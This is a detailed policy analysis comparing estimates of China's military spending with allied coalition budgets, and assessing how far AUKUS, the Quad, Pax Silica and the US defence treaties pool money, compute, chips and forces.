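China's official defence budget for 2025 was about $247 billion. According to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a regularly updated study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, this leaves out some military research, parts of the space programme and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary internal security force. SIPRI adds estimates of these items to the official budget. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London does the same and gets $341 billion,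 close to SIPRI's total.

The Pentagon's estimates of Chinese military spending have moved closer to Beijing's official defence budget. In 2002 it thought true spending might be four times the budget. Its 2024 report estimated that spending was 40 to 90 percent above the budget, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China’s Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*, and its 2025 report put the gap at 32 to 63 percent.

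Some analysts still believe China spends far more on its military than it discloses. National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending* reports an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that China spent up to $711 billion in 2022, nearly as much as the United States. The Heritage Foundation considers China's official figure, about 1.5 percent of GDP, implausibly low.

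Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) argue in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* that the highest estimates of Chinese spending count different things for China and the United States. An analyst who adds the armed police and veterans' pensions to the Chinese total should also add the coast guard and veterans' benefits to the American one. A 2020 Heritage study wrongly removed research from the American budget and added it to the Chinese one.

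Counting the same kinds of spending for both countries makes a large difference to the comparison. The US Department of Veterans Affairs alone spends $369 billion a year, more than SIPRI's estimate of China's total military spending. Fravel and colleagues put comparable American spending in 2024 at between $1,229 billion and $1,319 billion. Items outside the official budget make up about 30 percent of the Chinese total and 31 to 36 percent of the American total.

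### Adjusting for wages and prices

A yuan buys more of some military goods than the exchange rate suggests, and less of others. Fravel and colleagues illustrate the first case with soldiers' pay. A US Army sergeant who has held the rank for up to two years earns about $2,730 a month. A Chinese soldier of the same rank earns about 7,300 yuan, which is $1,014 at the market rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Since both salaries pay for the same job, the right rate for comparing spending on sergeants is about 2.7 yuan to the dollar.

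China's low wages do little to offset the cost of advanced equipment, because its manufacturers import many advanced parts or pay to develop their own. World Bank surveys found that machinery that cost a dollar in the United States cost 9.3 yuan in China in 2017, when the market exchange rate was 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

Suppose China spends 720 billion yuan on defence, or $100 billion at the market rate, with 30 percent going to personnel, 30 percent to operations and training, and 40 percent to equipment. The equipment share is close to the one Beijing last reported to the United Nations. The conversion rates below approximate those of Fravel and colleagues. Their personnel rate averages soldiers' pay with the prices of consumer goods such as food and clothing, and their operations rate allows for fuel, which sells at world prices.

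| | Billion yuan | $ billion at the market rate | Adjusted rate (yuan per dollar) | $ billion, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 216 | 30 | 3.4 | 63.5 |
| Operations and training | 216 | 30 | 5.2 | 41.5 |
| Equipment | 288 | 40 | 9.3 | 31.0 |
| **Total** | **720** | **100** | | **136** |

The personnel budget more than doubles, the equipment budget shrinks, and the total grows by 36 percent. Converting the same budget entirely at the World Bank's economy-wide rate of 4.2 yuan to the dollar would instead give $171 billion. The full calculation by Fravel and colleagues raises the estimate of Chinese spending by a factor of about 1.4, to $471 billion for 2024, or $474 billion with newer price data.

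Fravel and colleagues mainly criticise Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia. His *Debating defence budgets* (2021) also divides each budget into personnel, operations and equipment, and weights the three by their share of spending. It finds that China's 2019 budget bought 1.62 times as much as the market exchange rate implied. Fravel and colleagues object that Robertson's earlier work used a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for military labour, less than half the rate implied by actual pay scales. They also argue that a two-year Chinese conscript is not equivalent to an American professional, so cheap soldiers may be a sign of weakness.

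The two sides use similar multipliers, 1.4 and 1.6, despite the tone of their dispute. A later paper, *The Military Rise of China* (Robertson, 2024), puts Chinese spending in 2021 at 59 percent of American spending and attributes most of China's extra purchasing power to its larger number of personnel. Robertson also acknowledges that spending measures what goes into an army, not how well it fights.

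The rate for equipment is the weakest part of the lower estimate, because a survey of machinery prices is uncertain evidence of what a missile or a destroyer costs in a country with such large shipyards and factories. If equipment in the example kept its market value, the total would rise from $136 billion to $145 billion. The Economist also left equipment prices unadjusted in every country for its own estimate, which put Chinese spending in 2025 at $599 billion, according to Econostrum's *America’s Allies Now Outspend the US in Defense Purchasing Power* (2026).

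Fravel and colleagues also point out that China has fewer modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than a country spending $700 billion a year ought to have. This is good evidence against China having spent that much for a long time, but weaker evidence about the current year, because countries build up their fleets over decades.

| Estimate of Chinese spending | Year | $ billion | Adjusted for prices | Coalition's unadjusted $1,750 billion as a multiple |
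|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2025 | 247 | No | 7.1 |
| Pentagon | 2024 | 306–378 | No | 4.6–5.7 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | 336 | No | 5.2 |
| IISS | 2025 | 341 | No | 5.1 |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | 474 | Yes | 3.7 |
| The Economist | 2025 | 599 | Yes, except equipment | 2.9 |
| AEI (high estimate) | 2022 | 711 | Yes | 2.5 |

Doshi's figure of "more than twice" best matches the multiples at the bottom of this table. But the last three multiples understate the coalition's advantage, because they adjust Chinese spending for local prices but not coalition spending. Soldiers and repairs also cost less in Poland, South Korea and India than in the United States.

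*Allies surpassed the US in military budget purchasing power last year* (Höller 2026) reports The Economist's estimate that America's treaty allies spent about $1,060 billion after adjustment for purchasing power, or 111 percent of what the United States spent. The group includes Canada and Turkey but not India. Robertson found that the Indian and Turkish budgets each bought more than three times as much as market exchange rates implied. Removing Canada and Turkey and adding India, with the Indian and Turkish budgets both counted at three times their market value, gives a coalition total of about $2,160 billion including the United States. That is 3.6 times The Economist's figure for China, or about 2.0 times without the United States.

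The coalition therefore probably outspends China by 3.5 to 1 in real terms, well below SIPRI's ratio but well above Doshi's. The adjustment also raises India's budget from $92 billion to about $280 billion, largely because its soldiers earn so little, making India by far the coalition's biggest spender after the United States. The higher figure reflects the size of India's army more than its ability to fight at sea.

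### Pledges and the latest budgets

NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, up from a previous target of 2 percent. At least 3.5 percent of GDP must go to core defence (forces, weapons, operations and military pensions), and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) notes that Spain negotiated an exemption and that members will review the plan in 2029.

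If the EU and Britain together spent 3.5 percent of their current GDP on defence, they would spend about $950 billion a year. The increase of roughly $390 billion would exceed SIPRI's estimate of China's entire military spending. But China could raise its own spending in response. If it had spent 3.1 percent of GDP in 2025, as the United States did, its unadjusted total would have been about $610 billion.

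| | Share of GDP in 2025 | Latest budget | Pledge or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1% | Nearly $1.09 trillion for 2026 | $1.54 trillion requested for 2027 |
| European NATO members and Canada | 2.3% (NATO's count) | $634 billion for 2026, in 2021 prices | 3.5% plus 1.5% by 2035 |
| Japan | 1.4% | ¥8.9 trillion ($56 billion) requested for 2027 | ¥70 trillion over five years, under discussion |
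| South Korea | 2.6% | ₩72.6 trillion ($54.7 billion) for 2027 | – |
| Australia | 1.9% | – | An extra A$14 billion over four years |
| Taiwan | 2.1% | Over $35 billion proposed for 2027 | 5% by 2030 |
| China | 1.7% | $277 billion for 2026 (official) | Modernised forces by 2035 |

European members' spending rose faster in 2025 than in any year since 1953, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). Germany increased its budget by 24 percent to $114 billion and has changed its debt rules so that it can borrow for defence. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece will exceed 3.5 percent of GDP this year. Most other members spend between 2 and 3 percent, and ten spend just over 2.

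ICDS projects that NATO's European members and Canada could outspend the United States on defence by the end of the decade. The projection, which its author produced with ChatGPT, assumes that past trends continue. A large rise in American spending would make it wrong, and CSIS reports that the Trump administration has requested $1.54 trillion for 2027. Congress has not appropriated the money, but the proposed increase of about $450 billion would alone exceed SIPRI's figure for China's military spending, and it would put US spending far above Europe's.

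Some of the increase in European spending may reflect accounting rather than new money. SIPRI warns that the loosely defined target of 1.5 percent of GDP for defence-related spending invites creative accounting, citing Italy's reported attempt to count a bridge to Sicily. The core figures also differ by source. By SIPRI's method, 22 of NATO's 29 European members spent at least 2 percent of GDP in 2025, while NATO's early estimates showed every member with armed forces doing so.

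Japan's government says it met its defence spending target of 2 percent of GDP in the 2025 fiscal year, two years early, although SIPRI counts only 1.4 percent. The target covers "defence-related" spending, which presumably includes items that SIPRI leaves out. Xinhua's *What is Japan seeking with another record defense budget request?* (2026), an unfriendly Chinese account that relies on Japanese reporting, says the 2027 budget could end up near 10 trillion yen once officials set the missing amounts for some items.

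On 5 December, *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026) reported that Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government was considering a five-year defence budget of 70 trillion yen, up from 43 trillion in the current plan. At today's weak exchange rate, that would be about $88 billion a year, still less than India or Germany spends now.

South Korea's defence budget for 2027 is 7.3 percent higher than this year's, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). Taiwan, which is outside the coalition, plans the steepest rise, but its parties disagree about the funding. China's official budget grew by 7 percent this year, about the same rate as in recent years.

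### Where the forces are and what they are for

A large defence budget helps against China only if it pays for forces that could reach the western Pacific and the government is willing to send them. Most European money does not pay for such forces. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied Burden Sharing* finds that nearness to Russia is the strongest influence on how fast a European country's spending has grown. Since 2022, spending has risen by 134 percent in the Baltic states and by 126 percent in Scandinavia. Tanks, air defences and artillery shells suit a land war in Poland but are of little use in the Taiwan Strait.

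European forces also depend heavily on American ones. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, found that Europe could not conduct any major combat operation without American authorisation, software and weapons, according to Econostrum. If the United States moved its forces to Asia, Europe would have to replace them at home before it could send any help there. Europe's spending could still contribute indirectly by allowing American forces to leave Europe. In June the Pentagon announced a six-month review of its forces and bases in Europe.

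India's forces are mainly for use against Pakistan and along India's disputed land border with China. Its defence budget jumped in 2025 because of a short conflict with Pakistan, which pushed spending on military aircraft 50 percent above plan. Indian troops in the Himalayas tie down some Chinese forces, but they would not help break a blockade of Taiwan. South Korea spends much of its defence budget increase on missile defence and on missiles for striking North Korea.

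Japan's new spending is the most relevant to China. The Defence Ministry is buying long-range missiles, large numbers of cheap drones to intercept other drones, and AI for its command systems, according to Xinhua's *Japan's defense ministry to request record-high budget for FY2027* (2026). The fighting would also be in Japan, so its forces would not have to cross an ocean to reach it.

The United States has by far the largest defence budget but spreads its forces over several regions. Under its latest national security strategy, it seeks military dominance in the Western Hemisphere as well as deterrence of China, and this year it has fought a war with Iran. China can concentrate on its own neighbourhood, while American forces nearly always play what National Review calls an "away game". Part of the American budget pays for tankers, transport ships and distant bases that China would not need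 in a war near its coast.

As a rough calculation, suppose that in a Pacific war the United States could use half of what its budget pays for, Japan and Australia used everything, and the other members stayed out. The spending behind those forces would be $574 billion ($477 billion for the United States, $62 billion for Japan and $35 billion for Australia). That is 1.7 times SIPRI's figure for China and slightly less than The Economist's price-adjusted figure. China could not use everything either, since it has to guard its land borders and keep order at home. Even so, a lead of five to one could shrink to near parity.

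### Ships and munitions

China's defence spending has expanded its navy quickly. Doshi reports that China has the world's largest navy by number of ships and the largest stock of conventional cruise and ballistic missiles. West's *Global defence spending hits 2.63 trillion dollars* reports, from IISS figures, that China launched ten nuclear-powered submarines between 2021 and 2025, more than the United States in both number and tonnage. When Fravel and colleagues compared the two fleets in 2024, the United States still had more nuclear submarines, more carriers and more total tonnage.

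Extra money will not quickly increase US naval shipbuilding. In 2025 the United States put $13.9 billion into its Virginia-class attack submarines and $9.9 billion into its Columbia-class missile submarines, but a few yards with limited skilled labour have to build both. The coalition's spare shipbuilding capacity is in Japan and South Korea, whose productive yards mostly build merchant ships. Japan has agreed to use some of this capacity to supply Australia with the first three of ten Mogami-class frigates. The United States, Canada and Finland have a similar arrangement for icebreakers.

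Munitions are a more urgent problem. CSIS reports that wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have run down American stockpiles and that foreign customers are waiting longer for deliveries. A navy that runs out of missiles has to withdraw, and a larger budget can't quickly replace them because a new production line takes years to build.

Allies have started to add their own production lines. Lockheed Martin and the German firm Rheinmetall will make ATACMS short-range ballistic missiles in Germany, the first made outside the United States. NATO members also committed $1.6 billion to artillery shells at their summit this year. Most of the $50 billion in deals announced around that summit are still prospects, and European governments continue to protect national manufacturers in small home markets. Two big projects, a shared European fighter aircraft and a German frigate, have collapsed.

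CSIS describes industrial cooperation in Asia outside the AUKUS submarine partnership as "more aspirational than real". America's Asian partners still place about 70 percent of their arms orders outside the region. South Korea is the main exception to this weakness in production. Its manufacturers make complex weapons faster and more cheaply than most Western firms, and Poland signed a deal worth more than $14 billion with them in 2022. They could also supply other members in a Pacific war, but Seoul would probably want to keep much of their output in case North Korea attacked at the same time.

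## What AUKUS, the Quad and Pax Silica pool

No treaty obliges South Korea to share its missiles in a Pacific war, so it could keep them. Three newer arrangements, AUKUS, the Quad and Pax Silica, pool some of the coalition members' capacity. Only Pax Silica includes every member, and it requires the least of them.

| Arrangement | Coalition members | Their nominal GDP as a multiple of China's | The same at PPP | Legal form |
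|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS | United States, United Kingdom, Australia | 1.8 | 0.9 | Treaties on submarines and nuclear technology |
| Quad | United States, Japan, India, Australia | 2.0 | 1.4 | Joint statements |
| Pax Silica | All | 3.4 | 2.3 | Joint declarations |

The ratios use the IMF's figures for 2026 and include all of the members' output. The members have committed only a tiny fraction of that output to each other.

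### AUKUS and the submarine plan

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. CSIS (2026) describes two aims: stronger submarine forces, which officials call Pillar 1, and closer cooperation on advanced defence technology, which they call Pillar 2.

Under Pillar 1, Australia will replace its diesel-electric submarines with nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. Diesel-electric submarines must regularly come near the surface to recharge their batteries, which makes them easier to find. Nuclear-powered submarines can stay submerged for months and cover long distances quickly, which is a large advantage for a country thousands of kilometres from the South China Sea.

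| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | Up to four American submarines and one British one rotate through HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth |
| Early 2030s | Australia buys three Virginia-class submarines from the United States, with an option on two more |
| Late 2030s | Britain completes the first SSN-AUKUS, a new joint design, for its own navy |
| Early 2040s | A yard in Adelaide completes the first Australian-built SSN-AUKUS |

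The rotations come first, and the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney expects them to begin with a single American boat. These submarines already exist, so the coalition's fleet will not grow in 2027. But they will have a much shorter journey to the South China Sea from Perth than from Hawaii or California, and Perth is out of range of most Chinese conventional missiles.

HMAS Stirling could also return American submarines to service sooner. According to Defence Connect's *Despite current doubts, a way forward for AUKUS remains*, the Australian government expects the base to provide 1,800 days of submarine maintenance over five years, or about one submarine under repair at any time. The US Navy has a long maintenance backlog, so this would meaningfully increase the number of submarines that can go to sea.

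The sale of Virginia-class submarines to Australia, by contrast, mostly moves them from one member to another. American yards have recently delivered about 1.2 a year. The US Navy wants two a year, and the yards would have to build about 2.3 to also replace those sold to Australia. At the recent pace, three submarines equal two and a half years of production.

Australia is paying to raise that pace, in six instalments of A$800 million. The total, about US$3.1 billion, is less than a quarter of what the United States put into Virginia-class boats in 2025 alone. Shipyards in all three countries are also short of skilled workers, according to *The AUKUS Inflection*, a 2025 CSIS study by Charles Edel and Abraham Denmark, who helped set up AUKUS in the Biden administration. The study also found that the partners had made little progress even on special visas for project workers, RNZ (2025) reported.

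RNZ puts the estimated cost of Australia's commitment at A$368 billion (US$240 billion) over more than 30 years. Spread evenly over 30 years, that would be US$8 billion a year, more than a fifth of Australia's military spending in 2025.

It is less certain what Australia will get in return. Three-way and Australian–British treaties allow the partners to share naval nuclear technology and plan the new submarines, but any partner can leave the three-way treaty with a year's notice. When Congress authorised the sale of the Virginias in 2023, it required the president to certify, at least 270 days before a transfer, that the sale would not weaken America's own undersea forces. A future president could refuse, citing the slow pace of American shipyards. By then Australia would have paid most or all of its instalments.

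Denmark and Edel point out that this uncertainty hurts the United States too. They think Stirling is unlikely to become a maintenance hub for American submarines until Australia gets a clear signal that the United States will sell it the Virginias. The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS in 2025 and kept the plan, which reduces the uncertainty, but a review cannot bind the administration that will be in office when the first boat is due.

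British yards are a second bottleneck. Lowy Institute's *AUKUS is not on the rocks, despite the UK’s submarine troubles* (2026) accepts much of a former British admiral's criticism. Few of the Royal Navy's submarines are available at any time, HMS Agamemnon took more than a decade to build, and there are doubts about reactor core production. Britain will supply the reactors for the Australian SSN-AUKUS boats as well as its own, so a delay in making them would hold up construction in Adelaide no matter how well the Australian yard performs. The British rotation also looks fragile because the Astute class will have only seven submarines.

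*The Trump–Albanese Meeting and the Future of AUKUS*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, concludes that the partners have lowered the legal barriers to sharing technology, but that training workers and building submarines will take much longer. Edel (2026), in *AUKUS Turns Five*, similarly concludes that the partnership has put up "the scaffolding for deterrence" and now has to prove that it will hold. These assessments seem fair, since for the rest of this decade Pillar 1 will put the coalition's submarines in better locations and keep more of them fit for sea, but will not add new ones.

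### AUKUS technology trials

AUKUS Pillar 2 covers AI and autonomous systems, undersea vehicles, quantum technology, cyber operations, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare. It might produce results sooner than the submarine plan, because software and small uncrewed vehicles take less time to build than a nuclear reactor.

In a 2023 trial in Britain, the AUKUS partners flew drones from all three countries as one group to find and track military vehicles. Engineers retrained the AI models during the flight and exchanged them between the partners' aircraft. The exchange matters because a model trained only on one country's sensor data often performs badly on another's. The three countries have also worked on common algorithms for their P-8 patrol aircraft, so that a crew can analyse signals from any partner's sonar buoys.

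*AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the partners demonstrated crewed and autonomous maritime systems together off Southern California in October 2026. Such a demonstration can show that the systems exchange data and follow common commands. It is poor evidence of how they would perform against an enemy that jams their signals, and it does not commit any of the three navies to buy them.

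*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief by Bryce Barros for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes the gap between successful experiments and equipment that sailors and soldiers can use its main criticism. Barros wants the partners to start from a shared military problem instead of a promising technology. They would check whether existing equipment, different tactics or better links between their forces could solve it, and run experiments only on what remains. He would judge Pillar 2 by how well the resulting systems perform and how long they take to reach the first users, not by how many trials the partners hold.

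If the partners wanted to find Chinese submarines in a particular strait, for example, they might discover that their patrol aircraft could cover it if they shared data faster. They would then need a software change rather than a new drone. If a gap remained, they could test underwater vehicles against it, after agreeing what result would lead to an order. Barros's method is sensible, but it requires three defence ministries to agree on what they need most, which may be harder than agreeing to hold a trial.

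Denmark and Edel had already called Pillar 2's priority areas "too broad and unfocused", and The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025) warned that the pillar might end up as a collection of good intentions. More than a year later, ASPI is still making much the same point. Australia ordered dozens of Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines for A$1.7 billion through a national programme rather than Pillar 2.

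Pillar 2, unlike the submarine plan, could take in more countries. University of Navarra's *Almost five years into AUKUS* reports that Japan and South Korea have held formal consultations about joining some of Pillar 2's work. Their electronics firms and shipyards could help manufacture technology that the three partners have mostly only tested.

### The Quad and its Manila summit

The Quad has no treaty, permanent staff or common budget, and its members have no duty to defend one another as a group. The four navies train together every year in the Malabar exercise, but India treats it as separate from the Quad.

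On 17 November 2026 the four Quad leaders met in Manila for their first summit since September 2024. India had been due to host one in 2025, but it did not take place during a dispute with Washington over tariffs. The results appear in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026).

| Area | What the leaders announced or endorsed |
|---|---|
| AI | A "Super Intelligence Accelerator" for the Indo-Pacific |
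| Maritime surveillance | More sharing of information, and a joint exercise of patrol aircraft in 2027 |
| Cables | New undersea cables in the Indian Ocean, and Australian support for electricity cables |
| Cybersecurity | Closer cooperation |
| Business | A forum for company leaders in early 2027 |

The surveillance plan is the most useful of these to the coalition. The exercise will involve P-8 and P-3C aircraft, which search for ships and submarines with radar and sonar buoys. They will be flying together under the Quad's name for the first time. Surveillance is one of the goods that can be added together across members. If Indian aircraft watch the western approaches to the Strait of Malacca, through which much of China's imported oil passes, American and Australian aircraft can search elsewhere. The benefit depends on members quickly sharing what they find, and one exercise will not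 establish that they would do so in a crisis.

The AI plan has a grander name but less detail. US officials have begun to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and a footnote to the release confirms that the two terms mean the same in Australia, India and Japan. The Accelerator, which the foreign ministers had already announced in Atlanta, is meant to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI systems, their deployment and technical help. The release does not give a budget or state who will pay, which countries will benefit or when the work will begin.

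The Accelerator would help other countries in the region use AI from trusted suppliers, presumably mostly American ones. Even with ample funding, it would not improve the coalition's best model or give members more chips. Helping those countries could still be valuable, since a government that has built its tax office or hospitals around a Chinese system would find it harder to resist pressure from Beijing. But China is already offering them cheap open models, so a vague promise of help is unlikely to change many decisions.

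There is even less on minerals. The four foreign ministers launched a Critical Minerals Initiative in July 2025 to reduce dependence on single suppliers, but the Manila release does not contain the word "minerals". It mentions critical supply chains and expresses "grave concerns" about economic coercion, including arbitrary export restrictions. This probably refers to Chinese limits on rare earths, although the release never names China. The leaders did not promise to share stockpiles, buy from one another or respond together if Beijing cut off supplies to one of them.

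The Quad may contribute most by keeping India in regular contact with three countries whose forces it might one day want to work with. India would probably refuse a treaty, so only a looser group could include it.

### Who has signed Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and a separate statement on wider access to AI had 35.

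On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

| | Original declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia | December 2025 | Among the first ten |
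| India | February 2026 | Among the first ten |
| European Union | June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Netherlands | June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Taiwan | Guest at the launch | Not among the first ten |

The first ten therefore included every coalition member except the EU. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, said that the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands expected to sign within days. Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that his country planned to join Pax Silica, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

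Sources disagree about when the Netherlands, home to the chip equipment maker ASML, joined Pax Silica. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts it among the countries that formed the group in December 2025, but it is not on ITIF's list of founding signatories. The Dutch government took part in the launch but did not announce its formal participation until June.

Taiwan attended the Pax Silica launch only as a guest, like the EU, Canada and the OECD. Most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and some would hesitate to sign alongside it for fear of Beijing's reaction. Taiwanese companies can still take part in projects, but an initiative on chip supply chains is much weaker without the main chipmaking country as an equal member.

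The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents the step as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". The Commission had proposed a second Chips Act shortly before, to strengthen European production. By contrast, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a Euronews report that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". Global Times has an obvious interest in European quarrels with Washington, but the report is plausible because France has long objected to dependence on American technology.

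India was not at the launch and joined in February, on the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026) explains part of the appeal. In January 2025 the Biden administration had put India in a middle tier of countries that would need licences for advanced AI chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and Pax Silica goes further by offering trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. India has few chips to contribute, but its firms are among the world's ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that data centres need.

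### What the signatories have promised

The closest the *Pax Silica Declaration* comes to a commitment is a promise that the signatories "will endeavor" to provide access. Elsewhere they recognise, encourage, believe, support and seek. The declaration never uses "shall", the word that usually creates duties in treaties. It sets no quantities or deadlines, and a government that did nothing after signing would not be in breach of it. According to Tao, the Commission confirmed that the text is political and has no legal force.

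The San Francisco Declaration defines two categories of assets that members should protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Five working groups will deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

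Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, told the Financial Times that a chip's design, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. Common definitions are a reasonable place to start, since officials cannot jointly protect something they each define differently. Still, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The text also lacks a common list of controlled technologies, so each government still decides what its companies may sell to China.

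The money so far is modest. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip infrastructure, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or how much the department had spent. Even the full $250 million is only what America's largest technology companies plan to spend on computing clusters every three hours or so this year.

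The best-documented project is in Panama, which is not a coalition member. The State Department offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system to verify shipments of AI goods. Exporters would attach cryptographic proof of what a shipment contains, and AI software would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records and flag mismatches. Trusted cargo would pass through faster. Companies had eight days in August to apply. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence of a winner or work under way, though it cautions that a search of public records could have missed an award.

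Such a system might make chip smuggling harder if many ports adopted it. Panama is an odd place to start, because the known smuggling routes to China run through Southeast Asia. The State Department has left open the option of extending the project to other countries, which would make it much more useful.

Other projects are at an early stage. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and a school with Stanford University to train engineers and manufacturers. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people have already protested against an industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026).

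As of December 2026, Pax Silica has not measurably increased the coalition's supply of chips, minerals or compute. It is barely a year old, and large mines and factories take far longer than that to open. It has, however, brought in countries with resources the coalition otherwise lacks, such as Gulf investment funds and Chilean and Kazakh minerals.

### How the defence treaties differ

NATO and the American treaties with Japan and South Korea contain actual duties. The Japanese treaty commits each side to act against an armed attack on either of them in territory that Japan administers, so it does not oblige Japan to defend Hawaii or Guam. In exchange for American protection, Japan provides bases, which the United States may also use for the security of the wider region. The United States has promised to consult Japan before launching combat operations from these bases, so Japan would have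 a say in whether American aircraft could fly from its territory to defend Taiwan.

The South Korean treaty is formally more symmetrical, because it covers attacks in the Pacific area on territory that either country controls, which in principle includes Guam. In practice, the United States and South Korea have organised their alliance around North Korea, with a combined command under an American general.

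None of these treaties forces a government to go to war. NATO's Article 5 lets each member decide how to respond, and the US treaties with Japan and South Korea refer to each side's constitutional procedures. A member can also leave any of the three with a year's notice. A sceptic might conclude that they differ from Pax Silica mostly in wording.

The stronger argument for the treaties is the military arrangements governments have built on them. American troops live in Japan, South Korea and Germany and would be among the first casualties of an attack. Staffs have prepared joint war plans, and NATO has a permanent command structure that can direct forces from many countries. A government might be able to ignore the San Francisco Declaration just by missing a meeting, but it would have to break a treaty promise openly, with its own soldiers already in danger.

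Even treaty allies pool very little money. NATO's common budgets equal roughly 0.3 percent of its members' defence spending. South Korea promised in 2024 to pay about ₩1.5 trillion ($1.1 billion) towards the cost of American forces there in 2026. That payment is more than four times the size of the announced Pax Silica Fund.

The treaties also mainly link members to the United States. If the EU counts as one member, the coalition has seven members and 21 pairs. Only six pairs have a mutual defence treaty. Five include the United States, and the sixth is the EU and Britain, through NATO. If the United States stayed out of a war, the members in Asia would have no obligation to fight for one another.

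These commitments barely cover AI. No arrangement gives Japan or Germany a right to use American chips in an emergency, or obliges an American company to share its best model with allied governments. The compute coalition that Carnegie's researchers favour would fill some of these gaps, but it is still a proposal. The table shows what each arrangement covers now, and its last row lists what they all leave out.

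| | Money | Compute | Chips | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS | Australian payments for submarines and shipyards | Some shared military AI software, no shared compute | Nothing | Submarine rotations and planned sales, no new duty to fight |
| Quad | An AI fund of unstated size | Help for other countries to use AI | General concern about supply chains | Shared surveillance and a 2027 exercise |
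| Pax Silica | $250 million announced | An intention to give partners access | Common definitions and working groups | Nothing |
| NATO | Small common budgets | Nothing | Nothing | A duty to respond to attacks in the North Atlantic area |
| US–Japan treaty | Japanese support for American bases | Nothing | Nothing | A duty to respond to attacks on Japanese-administered territory |
| US–South Korea treaty | South Korean payments for American forces | Nothing | Nothing | A duty to respond to attacks in the Pacific area |
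| **Covered by none** | A large common fund for AI or industry | A right to use another member's chips or best model | A joint response if China cuts off supplies | A duty to defend Taiwan, or for Asian members to defend one another |

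## Why states join, free-ride or stand aside

How governments behave when a rival pulls ahead determines whether coalition members would share chips and AI models under pressure, or respond together if China cut off supplies. Political scientists have several competing theories about this behavior, and economists have a theory about who pays once an alliance exists.

### Four theories of balancing

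Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) argues that states tend to combine against one that grows much stronger than the rest. No world government can protect them from it, so the stronger state is dangerous whatever its plans. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz's summary of the idea: "In international politics, success leads to failure." States can balance externally, through alliances, or internally, by arming themselves and copying the leader's technology and institutions.

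In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argues that states form alliances in response to threats rather than power alone. He judges a threat by the other state's total strength, nearness, capacity to attack and apparent intentions. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States during the Cold War even though it was the stronger superpower, a choice that Waltz's theory has difficulty explaining. The Soviet Union was closer to them, had a huge army in the middle of Europe and seemed more aggressive.

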